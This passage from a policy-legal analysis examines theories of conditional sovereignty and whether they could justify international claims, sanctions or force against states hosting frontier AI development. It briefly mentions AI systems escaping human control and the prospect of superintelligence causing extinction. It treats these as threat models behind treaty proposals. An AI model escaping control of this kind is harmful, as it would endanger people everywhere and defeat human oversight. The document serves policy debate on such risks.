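This avoids Evans's objection to judging regimes by what they are. It also lets a state escape a new duty by refusing to negotiate it. The major powers would do most of the early negotiating, in a proposed group of sixteen that would settle terms among its members before seeking wider agreement. Smaller countries would join the discussion late, even if they had the most to lose.

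Haass (2016) returned to the outward duty in *Foreign Affairs* and called it "sovereign obligation". He distinguished it sharply from sovereignty as responsibility. R2P, he wrote, concerns what a government owes its own citizens, whereas sovereign obligation is what a country owes other countries. Sovereign obligation keeps the traditional respect for borders and leaves governments generally free to act as they wish at home, within widely accepted rules such as the Genocide Convention.

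A state's obligations depend on the subject. Haass thought sovereign obligation was furthest advanced in public health, where governments are already supposed to detect outbreaks, notify other countries and respond. In cyberspace, he wanted governments to refrain from prohibited attacks and do everything in their power to stop others from launching them from their territory. Climate change fits the idea well in principle, because carbon emitted in one country affects all the others, but governments cannot agree on how to divide the burden. Under the 2015 Paris agreement, each government sets its own target. Haass considered this a step towards sovereign obligation and suggested that wealthier governments offer incentives to countries that need help and consider penalties for those that break their pledges.

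He had also become more cautious about force, and now relied on the distinction between pre-emption and prevention, which he had once thought was breaking down. He saw some legal support for striking a weapon that is about to be used, but little international support for striking a programme that is still developing. He was not sure that such support would be desirable, because frequent preventive attacks would make the world more violent. He still thought that terrorism and proliferation might occasionally require force. The Strategist's *World Order 2.0* (2017), a shorter version of his argument, also provides for "sanctions or retaliation" against governments that break the rules in cyberspace. A state that breaches its sovereign obligations can therefore be penalised, but it does not thereby lose its general protection from intervention.

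Providence's *Paradigm Lost* (2017), a review of Haass's book *A World in Disarray*, calls the distinction between obligation and responsibility strained and almost semantic. The criticism of the wording is fair, because ICISS had itself applied responsibility to "both internal functions and external duties", as quoted in The American Interest's *An Evolving Hope That's Here to Stay* (2013). But the distinction is useful in practice because it allows a government to accept that it must warn its neighbours about an epidemic without conceding that they may invade if it mistreats its citizens.

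Haass expected progress to come from voluntary agreement, over years or decades, and he applied the idea to his own country. The United States had criticised China for ignoring the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though the United States had not ratified the treaty. He also argued that because the dollar is the world's main reserve currency, the Federal Reserve should take other countries' views into account when it sets interest rates. Eyal Benvenisti had already built a general theory of sovereignty on the same requirement, that states listen to outsiders before they make domestic decisions.

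### Benvenisti's trustees of humanity

Responsible sovereignty and sovereign obligation are mainly duties between governments, so they offer little to people whose own government is too weak or indifferent to press their case. Benvenisti, an Israeli international lawyer, starts with individuals instead.

Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, compared sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate separated from others by rivers or deserts, and sovereignty today to owning a small apartment in a high-rise that two hundred families share and none can leave. Governments routinely make decisions that shape the lives of people in distant countries, who have no meaningful say in them. He concluded that a state should act as a trustee of humanity as well as of its own people. He did not want to replace states with global institutions, partly because he thought states were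 needed to check those institutions.

Benvenisti gave three grounds for this view in *AJIL Symposium*, a discussion of the article held on the law blog Opinio Juris in July 2013. One is self-determination, which governments usually invoke to keep outsiders away. People value it because it lets them control their own lives. But even when a nation governs itself freely, foreign decisions about trade or a shared river can determine much of what happens to it. If each nation considers only its own members, people everywhere can lose control over their own lives.

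Another ground is the equal moral worth of all individuals. If foreigners matter equally as human beings, a government has to justify treating them differently from its citizens. It may have good reasons to give its citizens priority, and Benvenisti does not ask it to stop.

The remaining ground is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps others off part of it owes them an explanation. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, traced the idea back to Cicero, who compared the world to a theatre where people may keep their seats for the length of the show. Kant later wrote that originally nobody has a greater right than anyone else to be in a particular place. This ground applies well to forests, rivers and minerals. It applies less well to a decision such as a patent rule, which can harm foreigners without excluding them from any land, so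 in such cases the argument depends more on the other two grounds.

From these grounds Benvenisti derived a short list of duties:

- A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy.
- It must give the people its policies affect a voice in its decisions.
- It must accommodate foreign interests when this costs it nothing, and may even have to bear costs in a catastrophe.

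The duties apply to legislatures, governments and courts. They hold even if other states do not reciprocate, although a state can take a lack of reciprocity into account in a particular decision. Benvenisti kept them minimal because heavier duties could impose global burdens on some states without any fair way of sharing them, or leave too little room for a state to favour its own citizens. He borrowed the emphasis on procedure from administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, and expected hearings and accountability to produce better-informed and fairer policies.

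The duty to accept losses at home to help foreigners in a catastrophe is the most demanding and least definite. It applies most easily to an earthquake or a famine, where people clearly need help. If a policy only makes a catastrophe more likely, a government would first have to decide how large a risk to foreigners justifies a sure loss at home.

Benvenisti saw the duties in existing law, such as the right of ships to pass through straits and the doctrine that a state must not abuse its rights. His reply to the symposium gave a fuller example, in which Australia was suing Japan over whaling in the Antarctic. The whaling convention let a government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and Japan argued that neither the International Whaling Commission nor the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, could approve or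 disapprove its permits. Australia replied that Japan did not own the whales. In Australia's view, Japan had to show that its research had a genuine scientific purpose and seriously consider the Commission's opinion.

If Australia was right, Benvenisti wrote, Japan would have to publish more data and expert analysis and pay attention to its critics, but it would still make the final decision. He called this an "imperfect" obligation, meaning one that no court can enforce, but thought public shaming could make it effective. He left for later the harder question of whether judges should also be able to reject a state's reasons. Judges might be biased, know less than the government or stifle democratic debate. He suggested that international courts might review decisions about migratory species but not about a country's domestic stocks.

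The ICJ went further in 2014, when it ruled that Japan's whaling permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan left the Whaling Commission five years later and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The treaty had given judges more power than Benvenisti's minimal duties would, but Japan could withdraw from it. A duty that comes with sovereignty itself would still bind a state after it left an organisation.

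### Why trusteeship licenses no intervention

Benvenisti knew that states had often invoked humanity to disguise colonial rule and other illegitimate intervention. He argued that his theory works in the opposite direction, because trusteeship requires a state to let outsiders into its own decision-making, whereas R2P lets outsiders enter a state's affairs to protect people there. The duties limit what a sovereign may do and give it no new powers abroad. They fall most heavily on powerful countries because their decisions affect the most people.

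Benvenisti argued that people need trusteeship when they cannot check what someone with power over them is doing. They have no reason to assume that the trustee is honest or benevolent, so the trustee must prove that it is serving their interests. He also thought that proposals to redistribute wealth or protect human rights abroad often treat poor foreigners as objects of other people's kindness. He wanted to give them a voice so that they could defend their own interests.

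Benvenisti puts the burden of proof on every government, including the most powerful, whereas Feinstein and Slaughter would have put it on a few suspected regimes. Under his theory, a government that fails to explain itself faces mainly criticism. On the scale of outside claims, the theory directly supports requests for information and a hearing. It supports inspection only if the state agrees to it or has promised it in a treaty, and it provides no basis for force.

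### Objections and replies

In *AJIL Symposium*, Christopher McCrudden, a human rights lawyer at Queen's University Belfast, tested Benvenisti's theory on a dispute in his own country. British politicians were defying a European Court of Human Rights ruling on prisoners' right to vote, and some wanted to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. This could encourage governments with much worse records to ignore the court. McCrudden asked whether Britain had to consider that effect, and doubted that the theory would persuade anyone who did not already believe it did.

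McCrudden objected that Benvenisti had not explained why people have equal moral worth. Without that explanation, we cannot tell what equal worth requires. A more usual conclusion would be that states must not violate foreigners' human rights, which is a much weaker requirement than a duty to consider foreigners in every decision. McCrudden also found no historical evidence that humanity had collectively authorised states to hold their territories. He thought similar duties might be supported more simply by enlightened self-interest, the promises states make in treaties or their membership of a common community.

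Benvenisti replied that his argument needed no such historical event. He argued that individuals come before states because of their inherent dignity, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already recognises, and that states hold their powers in trust for individuals in past, present and future generations. He rejected McCrudden's alternatives because they could not persuade governments to change their behaviour without some assurance that others would do the same.

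This answers the historical objection, but it does not show that equal worth implies the duties. A government can endorse the Universal Declaration and still deny that foreigners deserve a hearing on its tax policy. Benvenisti's case against basing the duties on self-interest or promises is stronger. Self-interest gives a state no reason to hold back when it gains and only foreigners lose, and a promise covers only what the state has promised.

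McCrudden denied that the duties were minimal, because they would apply to any decision that might harm anyone abroad. Benvenisti largely conceded this. He added that a state must account for failing to improve foreigners' lives as well as for harming them, and that the obligation extends to judges and people who write think-tank reports. He denied that this was radical, noting that India's Supreme Court had recently refused the drug company Novartis extended patent protection, and in doing so had endorsed the Indian parliament's wish to keep medicines available to poor people outside India. The duties therefore cover much of government but require little in each case. Even so, hearing everyone its policies might affect would take up most of a state's time.

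Someone therefore has to decide which foreigners count. Jan Klabbers, an international lawyer at the University of Helsinki, listed this among the questions that a forty-page article could not settle. Political theorists cited in Benvenisti's article give different answers. Robert Goodin would include everyone whom a decision might possibly affect, which could give almost anyone a claim. Nancy Fraser would include those whose dealings with one another are subject to the same governing rules, which could exclude people who live outside a system of rules but still suffer its consequences.

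Klabbers (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, thought the most serious omission was what to do about a state that consistently ignores others' interests. Benvenisti's reply did not answer him directly, but his remark about shaming suggests that such a state would lose only its reputation, which may be enough for a government that cares about it. A stronger penalty would make the duty more effective but also give other states the kind of excuse for interference that Benvenisti was trying to avoid.

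Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob raise a related difficulty for theories that treat states as fiduciaries, who must act in someone else's interest. As David Luban summarises their argument, fiduciary duties govern how someone deliberates, while international law requires only that a state comply. A government could hold a hearing for foreigners after it had already decided. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, who defend a similar theory, reply that this argument misdescribes fiduciary relationships. If the government published its reasons, outsiders could at least check them, although a skilled official can find reasons for most decisions.

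Klabbers accepted that some parts of international law were moving in Benvenisti's direction, but said Benvenisti had left out evidence that other parts were not. His example was the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, in which Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river between them. The ICJ held that Uruguay should have informed the joint river commission and notified Argentina before authorising the mills. It also held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause serious harm across a border. But it found that the legal instruments Argentina relied on created no duty to consult the people living nearby. The judgment therefore gives much more support to a hearing for the neighbouring government than to one for the people affected. Benvenisti agreed that the case was a deviation he needed to explain, but left the explanation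 to later research.

In *AJIL Symposium*, Armin von Bogdandy and Dana Schmalz (2013) of the Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg supported Benvenisti's general idea but thought his comparison of the world to a high-rise made states look too similar. In their version of the building, some owners have special voting rights and a mansion out of town where they can get away from the neighbours. Von Bogdandy and Schmalz also objected that Benvenisti wrote about humanity as if it were a person who could assign powers to governments. They argued that humanity cannot form or express a single will, so they wanted international institutions to have a larger role.

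They also suggested that the meaning of a state's sovereignty should depend partly on its own constitution, so that countries more open to shared responsibilities could take on more of them. This might encourage willing states, but it would require the least of states whose constitutions show the least regard for foreigners. Benvenisti answered that "humanity" was just shorthand for all human beings. He welcomed stronger international bodies but worried that they could stifle domestic democracy, and pointed out that their decisions also affect outsiders. The European Union, for example, would still have some minimum obligations to non-Europeans affected by its decisions.

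### Luban's responsibility to humanity

Luban, an American legal philosopher, wanted to make trusteeship more demanding. In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, Luban (2018) argued that sovereignty should include a "responsibility to humanity", or R2H. He was concerned with dangers that no state can control alone, including climate change, pandemics and mass migration. He also included cheap technologies, such as hacking tools, armed drones and biological weapons, that let small groups do damage that once required an army. A state that protected human rights perfectly at home could still leave its people exposed to all of these dangers.

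He found R2P too narrow for such dangers and too closely associated with military intervention. He proposed to widen it to all matters of grave international concern, and to respond to a state that fails in its duty usually with legal and political measures instead of military ones. In particular, states would have to cooperate against threats to peace. He did not claim that this was already law, but hoped it would gradually become law as institutions developed to enforce it. He saw small beginnings in World Trade Organization rulings that require governments to consider foreigners' interests, and in the Aarhus Convention, which gives people in one member country access to environmental information held in another.

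Luban noted that Benvenisti largely avoided conflicts between the interests of citizens and foreigners by requiring a state to help when doing so places no burden on its own people. But cooperation against a serious threat will often require sacrifices. Luban argued that citizens are part of humanity too. A government also has duties to their grandchildren, he added, who will face worse dangers if it delays, so short-term sacrifices can serve the people who make them.

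This argument is persuasive about a pandemic or a war that would reach everyone. It does not settle a case where one country takes most of the benefit and others bear most of the danger. Even where all would gain, Luban admits that each state has reason to let the others do the work, and he calls for ingenuity in designing institutions to overcome that problem. Without such institutions, a state that accepts responsibility to humanity may fall behind those that do not.

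### What the law already requires

Customary international law already requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states, so this duty to outsiders needs no new theory of sovereignty. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged land in the American state of Washington. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty more fully in articles adopted in 2001, which require a state to authorise risky activities in advance, assess the danger, notify states likely to be affected and consult them about precautions. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, but only where the harm would come through physical consequences. Because the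 duty is to take care, a state that took proper precautions has not necessarily breached it when an accident happens. A state that breaches the duty must stop and make good the damage, but it keeps its full sovereignty, and other states gain no right to use force against it.

The ICJ applied this duty to greenhouse gases in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested. The Court advised that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that fails to do so may have to stop the wrongful conduct and pay compensation. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight as statements of existing law.

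The opinion also uses the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing intergenerational equity, the principle that people alive today should leave decent living conditions to future generations. The Court used that principle as a guide to interpreting other rules. It did not adopt a general theory that governments hold their powers in trust for foreigners, or say that foreigners are entitled to a hearing before a government makes policy.

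Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, nevertheless sees a "striking convergence" between the Court's opinion and his theory. On his reading, the Court rejected the idea that a sovereign's responsibilities are purely domestic, placed sovereignty within a wider legal order and required states to consider others. He acknowledges that the opinion also develops trusteeship in ways he had not foreseen. He then uses his theory to answer when states' obligations concerning greenhouse gas emissions arise, a question he thinks the Court left open.

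The opinion gives good support to Benvenisti's claim that sovereignty comes with outward duties, although the duty to prevent transboundary harm had established this decades earlier. It gives less support to the distinctive part of his theory, the right of affected foreigners to be heard. Unlike future generations, who need someone alive now to speak for them, foreigners can speak for themselves, and Benvenisti called states trustees mainly to make governments listen to them.

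## The case for applying the doctrine to frontier AI

Someone who wanted to extend sovereignty as responsibility to a state that hosts frontier AI could argue as follows:

1. Sovereignty protects a state from interference only while the state meets certain duties.
2. One of those duties is not to expose people to catastrophe.
3. The development of frontier AI may expose people to catastrophe.
4. The state where the development takes place is unwilling or unable to prevent this.
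5. Others therefore acquire a claim over how that state conducts or permits the development.

Very few people have argued for applying the responsibility to protect to frontier AI. The literature that applies the doctrine to AI by name is little more than one essay on an internet forum, whose author was mainly concerned with pandemics. Lawyers have defended some of the premises separately, and other writers have reached similar conclusions about AI without relying on the doctrine.

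### Whose lives are in danger

The argument can take two forms, depending on whether the host state endangers its own population or people abroad. The first fits the Commission's test of just cause fairly well, because that test counts deaths caused by state neglect. A government that knowingly let a company build a system likely to kill much of its population could meet the test even if it intended no harm. Under the narrower 2005 text, danger to the state's own population cannot justify force unless the government's conduct also amounts to one of the four crimes.

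The inward route is also odd because a Kenyan who fears that American AI will kill her family would have to complain that the United States is failing Americans. Under the outward route, she could complain on her own behalf. That route's best foundation in the doctrine is the Commission's little-noticed clause on threats to people outside a state, which covers actions by anyone, including a private company.

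An AI system that escaped human control would probably endanger people everywhere, so both routes would apply. When the benefits and dangers fall in different countries, one route may apply without the other. Suppose that criminals use an American model to shut down hospitals in countries with poor computer security, while the United States suffers little. The United States might then have failed foreigners without failing its own people, so only the outward route would apply.

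### Who supports the premises

ICISS and Haass's 2003 speech both support the idea that a state can lose some of its protection. Benvenisti and Haass, in his later work, say more about what a state owes outsiders, but neither thinks that a state forfeits its protection by neglecting them. Anyone who adopts their view of this duty must therefore find support for the penalty elsewhere, and Benvenisti and Haass might well object to combining the two. Daalder is the clearest example of a writer who accepted both the duty and the penalty.

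Support for the claim that frontier AI may cause a catastrophe comes largely from people who study or build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In the survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

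In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chain to agree on what the technology should never be allowed to do. It is a separate question whether a risk can amount to a failure of duty when experts' estimates of it differ so much.

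The premise that host states are unwilling or unable to act needs the most adjustment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) offers some evidence of unwillingness, noting that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and that California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harms from AI in 2024. California has since passed a narrower law requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so unwillingness is a matter of degree.

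ICISS applied "unable" mainly to weak or collapsed states. The United States and China can each stop companies on their own territory, but doing so would not protect their people from the danger created by developers elsewhere. Druzin and colleagues describe the competition between developers, and between countries, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side is driven to compete although all would do better if they cooperated. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Outsiders would therefore help a host state most by getting its rivals to stop as well, rather than by taking over its government's duties as they might in a collapsed state.

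The premise also assumes that we can tell which state is the host. At present, frontier systems depend on large data centres in a few countries. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) warns that this may not last long, because capable models are starting to run on equipment outside such centres. If that continues, a government will have less power over the systems on its territory, and outsiders will find it harder to identify the government responsible.

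International lawyers also use the phrase "unwilling or unable" in a contested argument about self-defence. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes the claim that a state may use force against an armed group in another country, without that country's consent, if the group has attacked that state and the local government will not or cannot deal with the threat. This claim depends on an armed attack, so despite the shared wording, it does not give outsiders a right to use force against a state that merely permits risky AI research.

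### Extending R2P to existential risk

*What if states don't listen?* is the essay that comes closest to the full argument. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Its author, who has a background in international relations and law, wrote it for a 2022 contest for criticism of the effective altruism movement. It concerns existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

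The author argues that people working on these risks had tried to inform governments, build their capacities or give them incentives to cooperate. None of this helps when a government understands the problem, has the means to address it and refuses. One example is Indonesia, which stopped scientists from sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with foreign laboratories after reporting 116 human cases, 81 per cent of them fatal. The author discusses AI mainly through a hypothetical case, in which a state invests in dangerous biological or AI research, or researchers move there because they know nobody will prosecute them.

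The author then invokes the responsibility to protect, arguing that if a state can lose the protection of sovereignty by failing to prevent mass atrocities against its citizens, the principle should weigh far more heavily when the possible atrocity is "global and transgenerational". The number of potential victims makes the comparison forceful. But the atrocities that governments listed in 2005 are crimes, and an unintended laboratory accident would not usually be one. The Commission's broader test would have supported the argument better.

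The essay also overstates what happens to a state that fails to meet its responsibilities, calling it non-sovereign and giving Libya in 2011 as an example. The Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, but in the same resolution it reaffirmed its commitment to Libya's sovereignty. ICISS also thought a state kept its sovereignty in law during an intervention. The author adds that someone who rejects R2P might still be able to defend intervention as self-defence, but does not develop this.

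The practical proposals are more modest than the theory:

- A new UN unit would investigate worrying technological developments and send teams to any country.
- The Secretary-General would use a special legal mechanism to investigate such developments and recommend sanctions to the Security Council.
- States would adopt a Universal Declaration against Extinction, which would make them responsible for irresponsible technological development within their borders.

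The author offers these proposals as starting points for debate, estimates that a robust case would take at least a book, and would accept uneven enforcement as better than none. The author comes from a country that has seen the worst of American military intervention and is therefore wary of weakening sovereignty. This may explain why the proposals focus on investigation and sanctions, although the theory would allow more.

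A declaration against extinction would not bind states by itself. Its model, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, did not bind them either, but it led to treaties that did. Druzin and colleagues think those treaties already contain a duty to regulate AI.

### A duty to regulate from the right to life

Law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden of the Chinese University of Hong Kong argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk is real. Their two main arguments are that states must take precautions against uncertain but catastrophic dangers, and that the human right to life requires the same.

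The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Druzin and colleagues note that states have since applied the principle to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They conclude that it also covers AI, where waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

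Lawyers dispute nearly every part of this, as the three authors acknowledge. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as a general or customary rule. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making it customary. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law the principle was still restricted to the environment, which would exclude AI.

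It is also unclear whether the principle requires states to act or only permits them to. Druzin and colleagues prefer the stronger reading, relying on the same tribunal's view that a state must take care wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". On the weaker reading, precaution would help a government that restricted dangerous AI products defend itself against a trade-law complaint, but a government that did nothing would break no rule. Druzin and colleagues would also like developers to prove that their systems are safe before selling them. They accept that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ declined to adopt it in *Pulp Mills*.

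Critics object that precaution ignores the benefits of AI. The American legal scholar John McGinnis argues that the benefits are certain while the existential danger is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, whose work opponents of precaution often cite, accepts the precautionary principle for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good answer to critics who rely on Sunstein. But it doesn't settle how much a government should give up, and a "cost-effective" measure could be anything from a reporting rule to a ban.

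Druzin and colleagues turn to human rights partly because human rights courts and committees already hear complaints, whereas it might be hard to find a court with the power to decide how precaution applies to AI. The right to life binds states and places no direct legal duty on AI companies. But states must protect people from threats they did not create, including natural disasters and dangerous businesses, so a government cannot excuse itself by saying a private company built the system.

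The argument is hard to extend from known dangers to uncertain ones. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. A possible AI catastrophe at an unknown date would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2019 the Committee wrote that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies, and it endorsed precaution against environmental dangers.

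Their precedents are less helpful than they seem. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the Committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to islanders' lives in ten to fifteen years, but it found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The European Court has required precautions at a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes before any disaster occurred. But engineers understand how a reservoir can kill the people living below it, while experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction at all.

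To extend the duty to foreigners, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which found that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad caused by activity on its territory. They write that this principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life, including AI, but the opinion was about environmental damage. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights refused to take a similar step in a climate case brought by six young people in Portugal against more than thirty other states, holding that the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction.

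The main host states are also hard to hold to duties under these treaties. The United States has ratified the Covenant but maintains that its duties under it extend only to people on its territory, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is customary law and so binds states regardless of what they have ratified. That argument supports a state's duty to protect its own population, but it helps foreigners less because it is still disputed whether the right applies across borders. The article therefore supports the inward route better than the outward one.

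If the duty exists, a state must assess the risks of AI development and create a system for licensing and supervising it. It must also investigate and prosecute those responsible if AI kills people. Druzin and colleagues leave the details of regulation to others. They expect pressure to come from litigation, damage to a state's reputation and cooperation between governments. They never invoke the responsibility to protect, and their argument does not imply that a state loses its protection from interference if it breaches the duty.

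### Self-defence against superintelligence

A state can also make demands about another state's AI without claiming that that state has failed as a sovereign. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors say they are not well versed in international law. Members would ban training AI systems with more than a fixed amount of computing power, register large groups of AI chips and admit inspectors to suspected sites within 24 hours.

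Article XII of the draft bases enforcement on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. A member could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that anyone was developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or was about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware, and could be directed at states that never joined. A member may leave after twelve months' notice, during which it must give up its large groups of chips or make them unusable. It could still be attacked after leaving if it pursued superintelligence.

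Several of the treaty's conditions resemble the Commission's tests for military action. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Nobody may use an operation to change a regime or take territory. The acting state must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. But the treaty lets a single member decide to attack, and its fifteen-seat Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards, whereas the Commission never endorsed action by one state on its own judgement.

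The appeal to self-defence is legally doubtful. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training an AI system is not one. The draft calls early action "pre-emptive", although it requires only that prohibited development be imminent, not an attack. It also assumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Acting on that basis is prevention in the sense that Haass came to distrust. Members can promise one another not to treat such strikes as aggression, but they cannot make that promise for a state that has not joined.

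An annotation to the draft compares the danger from a single superintelligence with that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If the comparison is right, many people would think an attack on a data centre justified regardless of current law. This argument does not depend on the host government's character or how well it treats its people, so it avoids Evans's objection to judging regimes. But it requires much more confidence about the danger than the numbered argument, which requires only that a catastrophe is possible and that the host state has neglected it.

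Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China. They argue from the size of the risk and hardly rely on theories of sovereignty. Other countries would join in return for security and access to permitted AI, and those that refused could face economic sanctions. The two main host states would therefore make claims on other countries, which is nearly the reverse of the numbered argument. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

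The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, promotes a strategy it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which requires no agreement between states. Under this strategy, a state that aggressively pursued AI dominance would face the threat of preventive sabotage by its rivals. This theory of deterrence may predict how rivals would behave, but it doesn't show that they would have a right to sabotage another state's AI development.

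### The sovereignty of the threatened state

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, uses sovereignty in another way in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. He argues that nobody could control a superintelligent system and that it would "strip all states of their sovereignty". Governments often use "AI sovereignty" to mean domestic control of the data, computing power, talent and energy that AI needs, as *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) explains. Browne replies that such control would not make a country sovereign if humans lost control of AI itself.

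He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' models only with their consent and could not protect the country from a system built abroad. He thinks all governments should be able to agree to a ban because none gains from a technology that nobody can control. He does not claim that Britain may coerce other states.

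This argument appeals to the same value that opponents of intervention want to protect, so a government could accept it without accepting that sovereignty is conditional. But it leaves open what a host state owes other states if they disagree about the danger. An accident also would not breach the rule of non-intervention, because a company that loses control of its system has not coerced anyone on a government's behalf.

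The rule does cover deliberate misuse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure others that it would not use advanced AI to "trample" their sovereignty. One suggestion is that developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Such promises would do little to prevent the accident that Browne fears. A threatened state would need to invoke something like the outward duty of other states to take care that activities within their borders do not harm people abroad.

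### What the arguments would justify

The more coercive the claim, the more outsiders have to prove. If they ask a government what its companies' safety tests have found, they need to show only that the danger is plausible and could reach them. To justify sanctions under the doctrine, they would also have to show that the government had failed in its duty. To justify force, they would need evidence that large-scale loss of life is likely, and a reasonable prospect that an attack would not make matters worse.

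| Argument | Claims it would support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inward route, under ICISS | Information, a hearing, safeguards and economic pressure; force in principle | The test of reasonable prospects rules out force against major powers |
| Outward route, under ICISS | Probably the same, on behalf of the foreigners in danger | The Commission did not specify measures for this case |
| *What if states don't listen?* | UN investigation and sanctions, with force left open | Sanctions would need the Security Council's approval |
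| Druzin and colleagues | Information and cooperation, and a demand that the host state regulate | The duty to foreigners is disputed, and the state chooses how to regulate |
| Draft treaty | All five levels, including force by a single member | Its legal basis against non-members is weak |
| Browne | A negotiated ban, with safeguards if states agree to them | A host state can refuse |

The 2005 version of R2P would support much less than the Commission's version. Only the draft treaty would openly authorise an attack on a major power's data centres. It bases that authority on self-defence and its members' consent, rather than on a finding that the host state has failed in its responsibilities.

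## The objection that conditional sovereignty serves the strong

ICISS expected that nobody could use force against a permanent member of the Security Council, and Feinstein and Slaughter exempted China from their duty to prevent. Critics in former colonies object mainly to such exemptions. In their view, strong states write and enforce rules that only weak states have to obey.

Their objection contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

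- Making sovereignty conditional revives the colonial "standard of civilisation", by which European powers decided which peoples counted as sovereign.
- Strong states apply the conditions selectively, sparing themselves and their friends.
- Blaming a state for failing hides what outsiders did to make it fail.

### The standard of civilisation

In the nineteenth century, European lawyers reserved full sovereignty for states they considered civilised. China, Japan and Siam had to let European consuls try Europeans on their soil until they could show that their courts met European expectations. Peoples without a recognisable state could lose their territory altogether.

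The political scientist Mohammed Ayoob compared this with sovereignty as responsibility in a 2002 article on humanitarian intervention. *Forcible protection of nationals abroad*, which draws on Ayoob, explains the worry that once sovereignty includes a minimum standard of human rights, powerful states can treat states that fall short as targets. Elsewhere, Ayoob pointed out that postcolonial governments are trying to establish order within a few decades and under foreign scrutiny, whereas European states took centuries and were often brutal. This may explain why some young states are violent, but it gives their victims little reason to accept that violence.

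*The limits of sovereignty as responsibility* (Getachew, 2018) makes this objection most carefully. Adom Getachew, a political theorist at the University of Chicago, argues that the equality of states is a recent achievement, though people often trace it to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Colonial powers ranked nations, and the new states of the mid-twentieth century overturned that ranking by entering the UN as full members. If a state keeps its rights against outsiders only while it does its duty at home, someone has to assess its performance, and states that pass then rank above those that have not. Getachew quotes Slaughter, who wrote in 2005 that sovereignty misused "could become sovereignty denied".

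Getachew acknowledges that ICISS and the UN deny making sovereignty conditional, and that the four crimes of 2005 are a far narrower standard than civilisation was. But she argues that the logic still leads to a hierarchy in which outsiders can curtail the sovereignty of weak, mostly postcolonial states.

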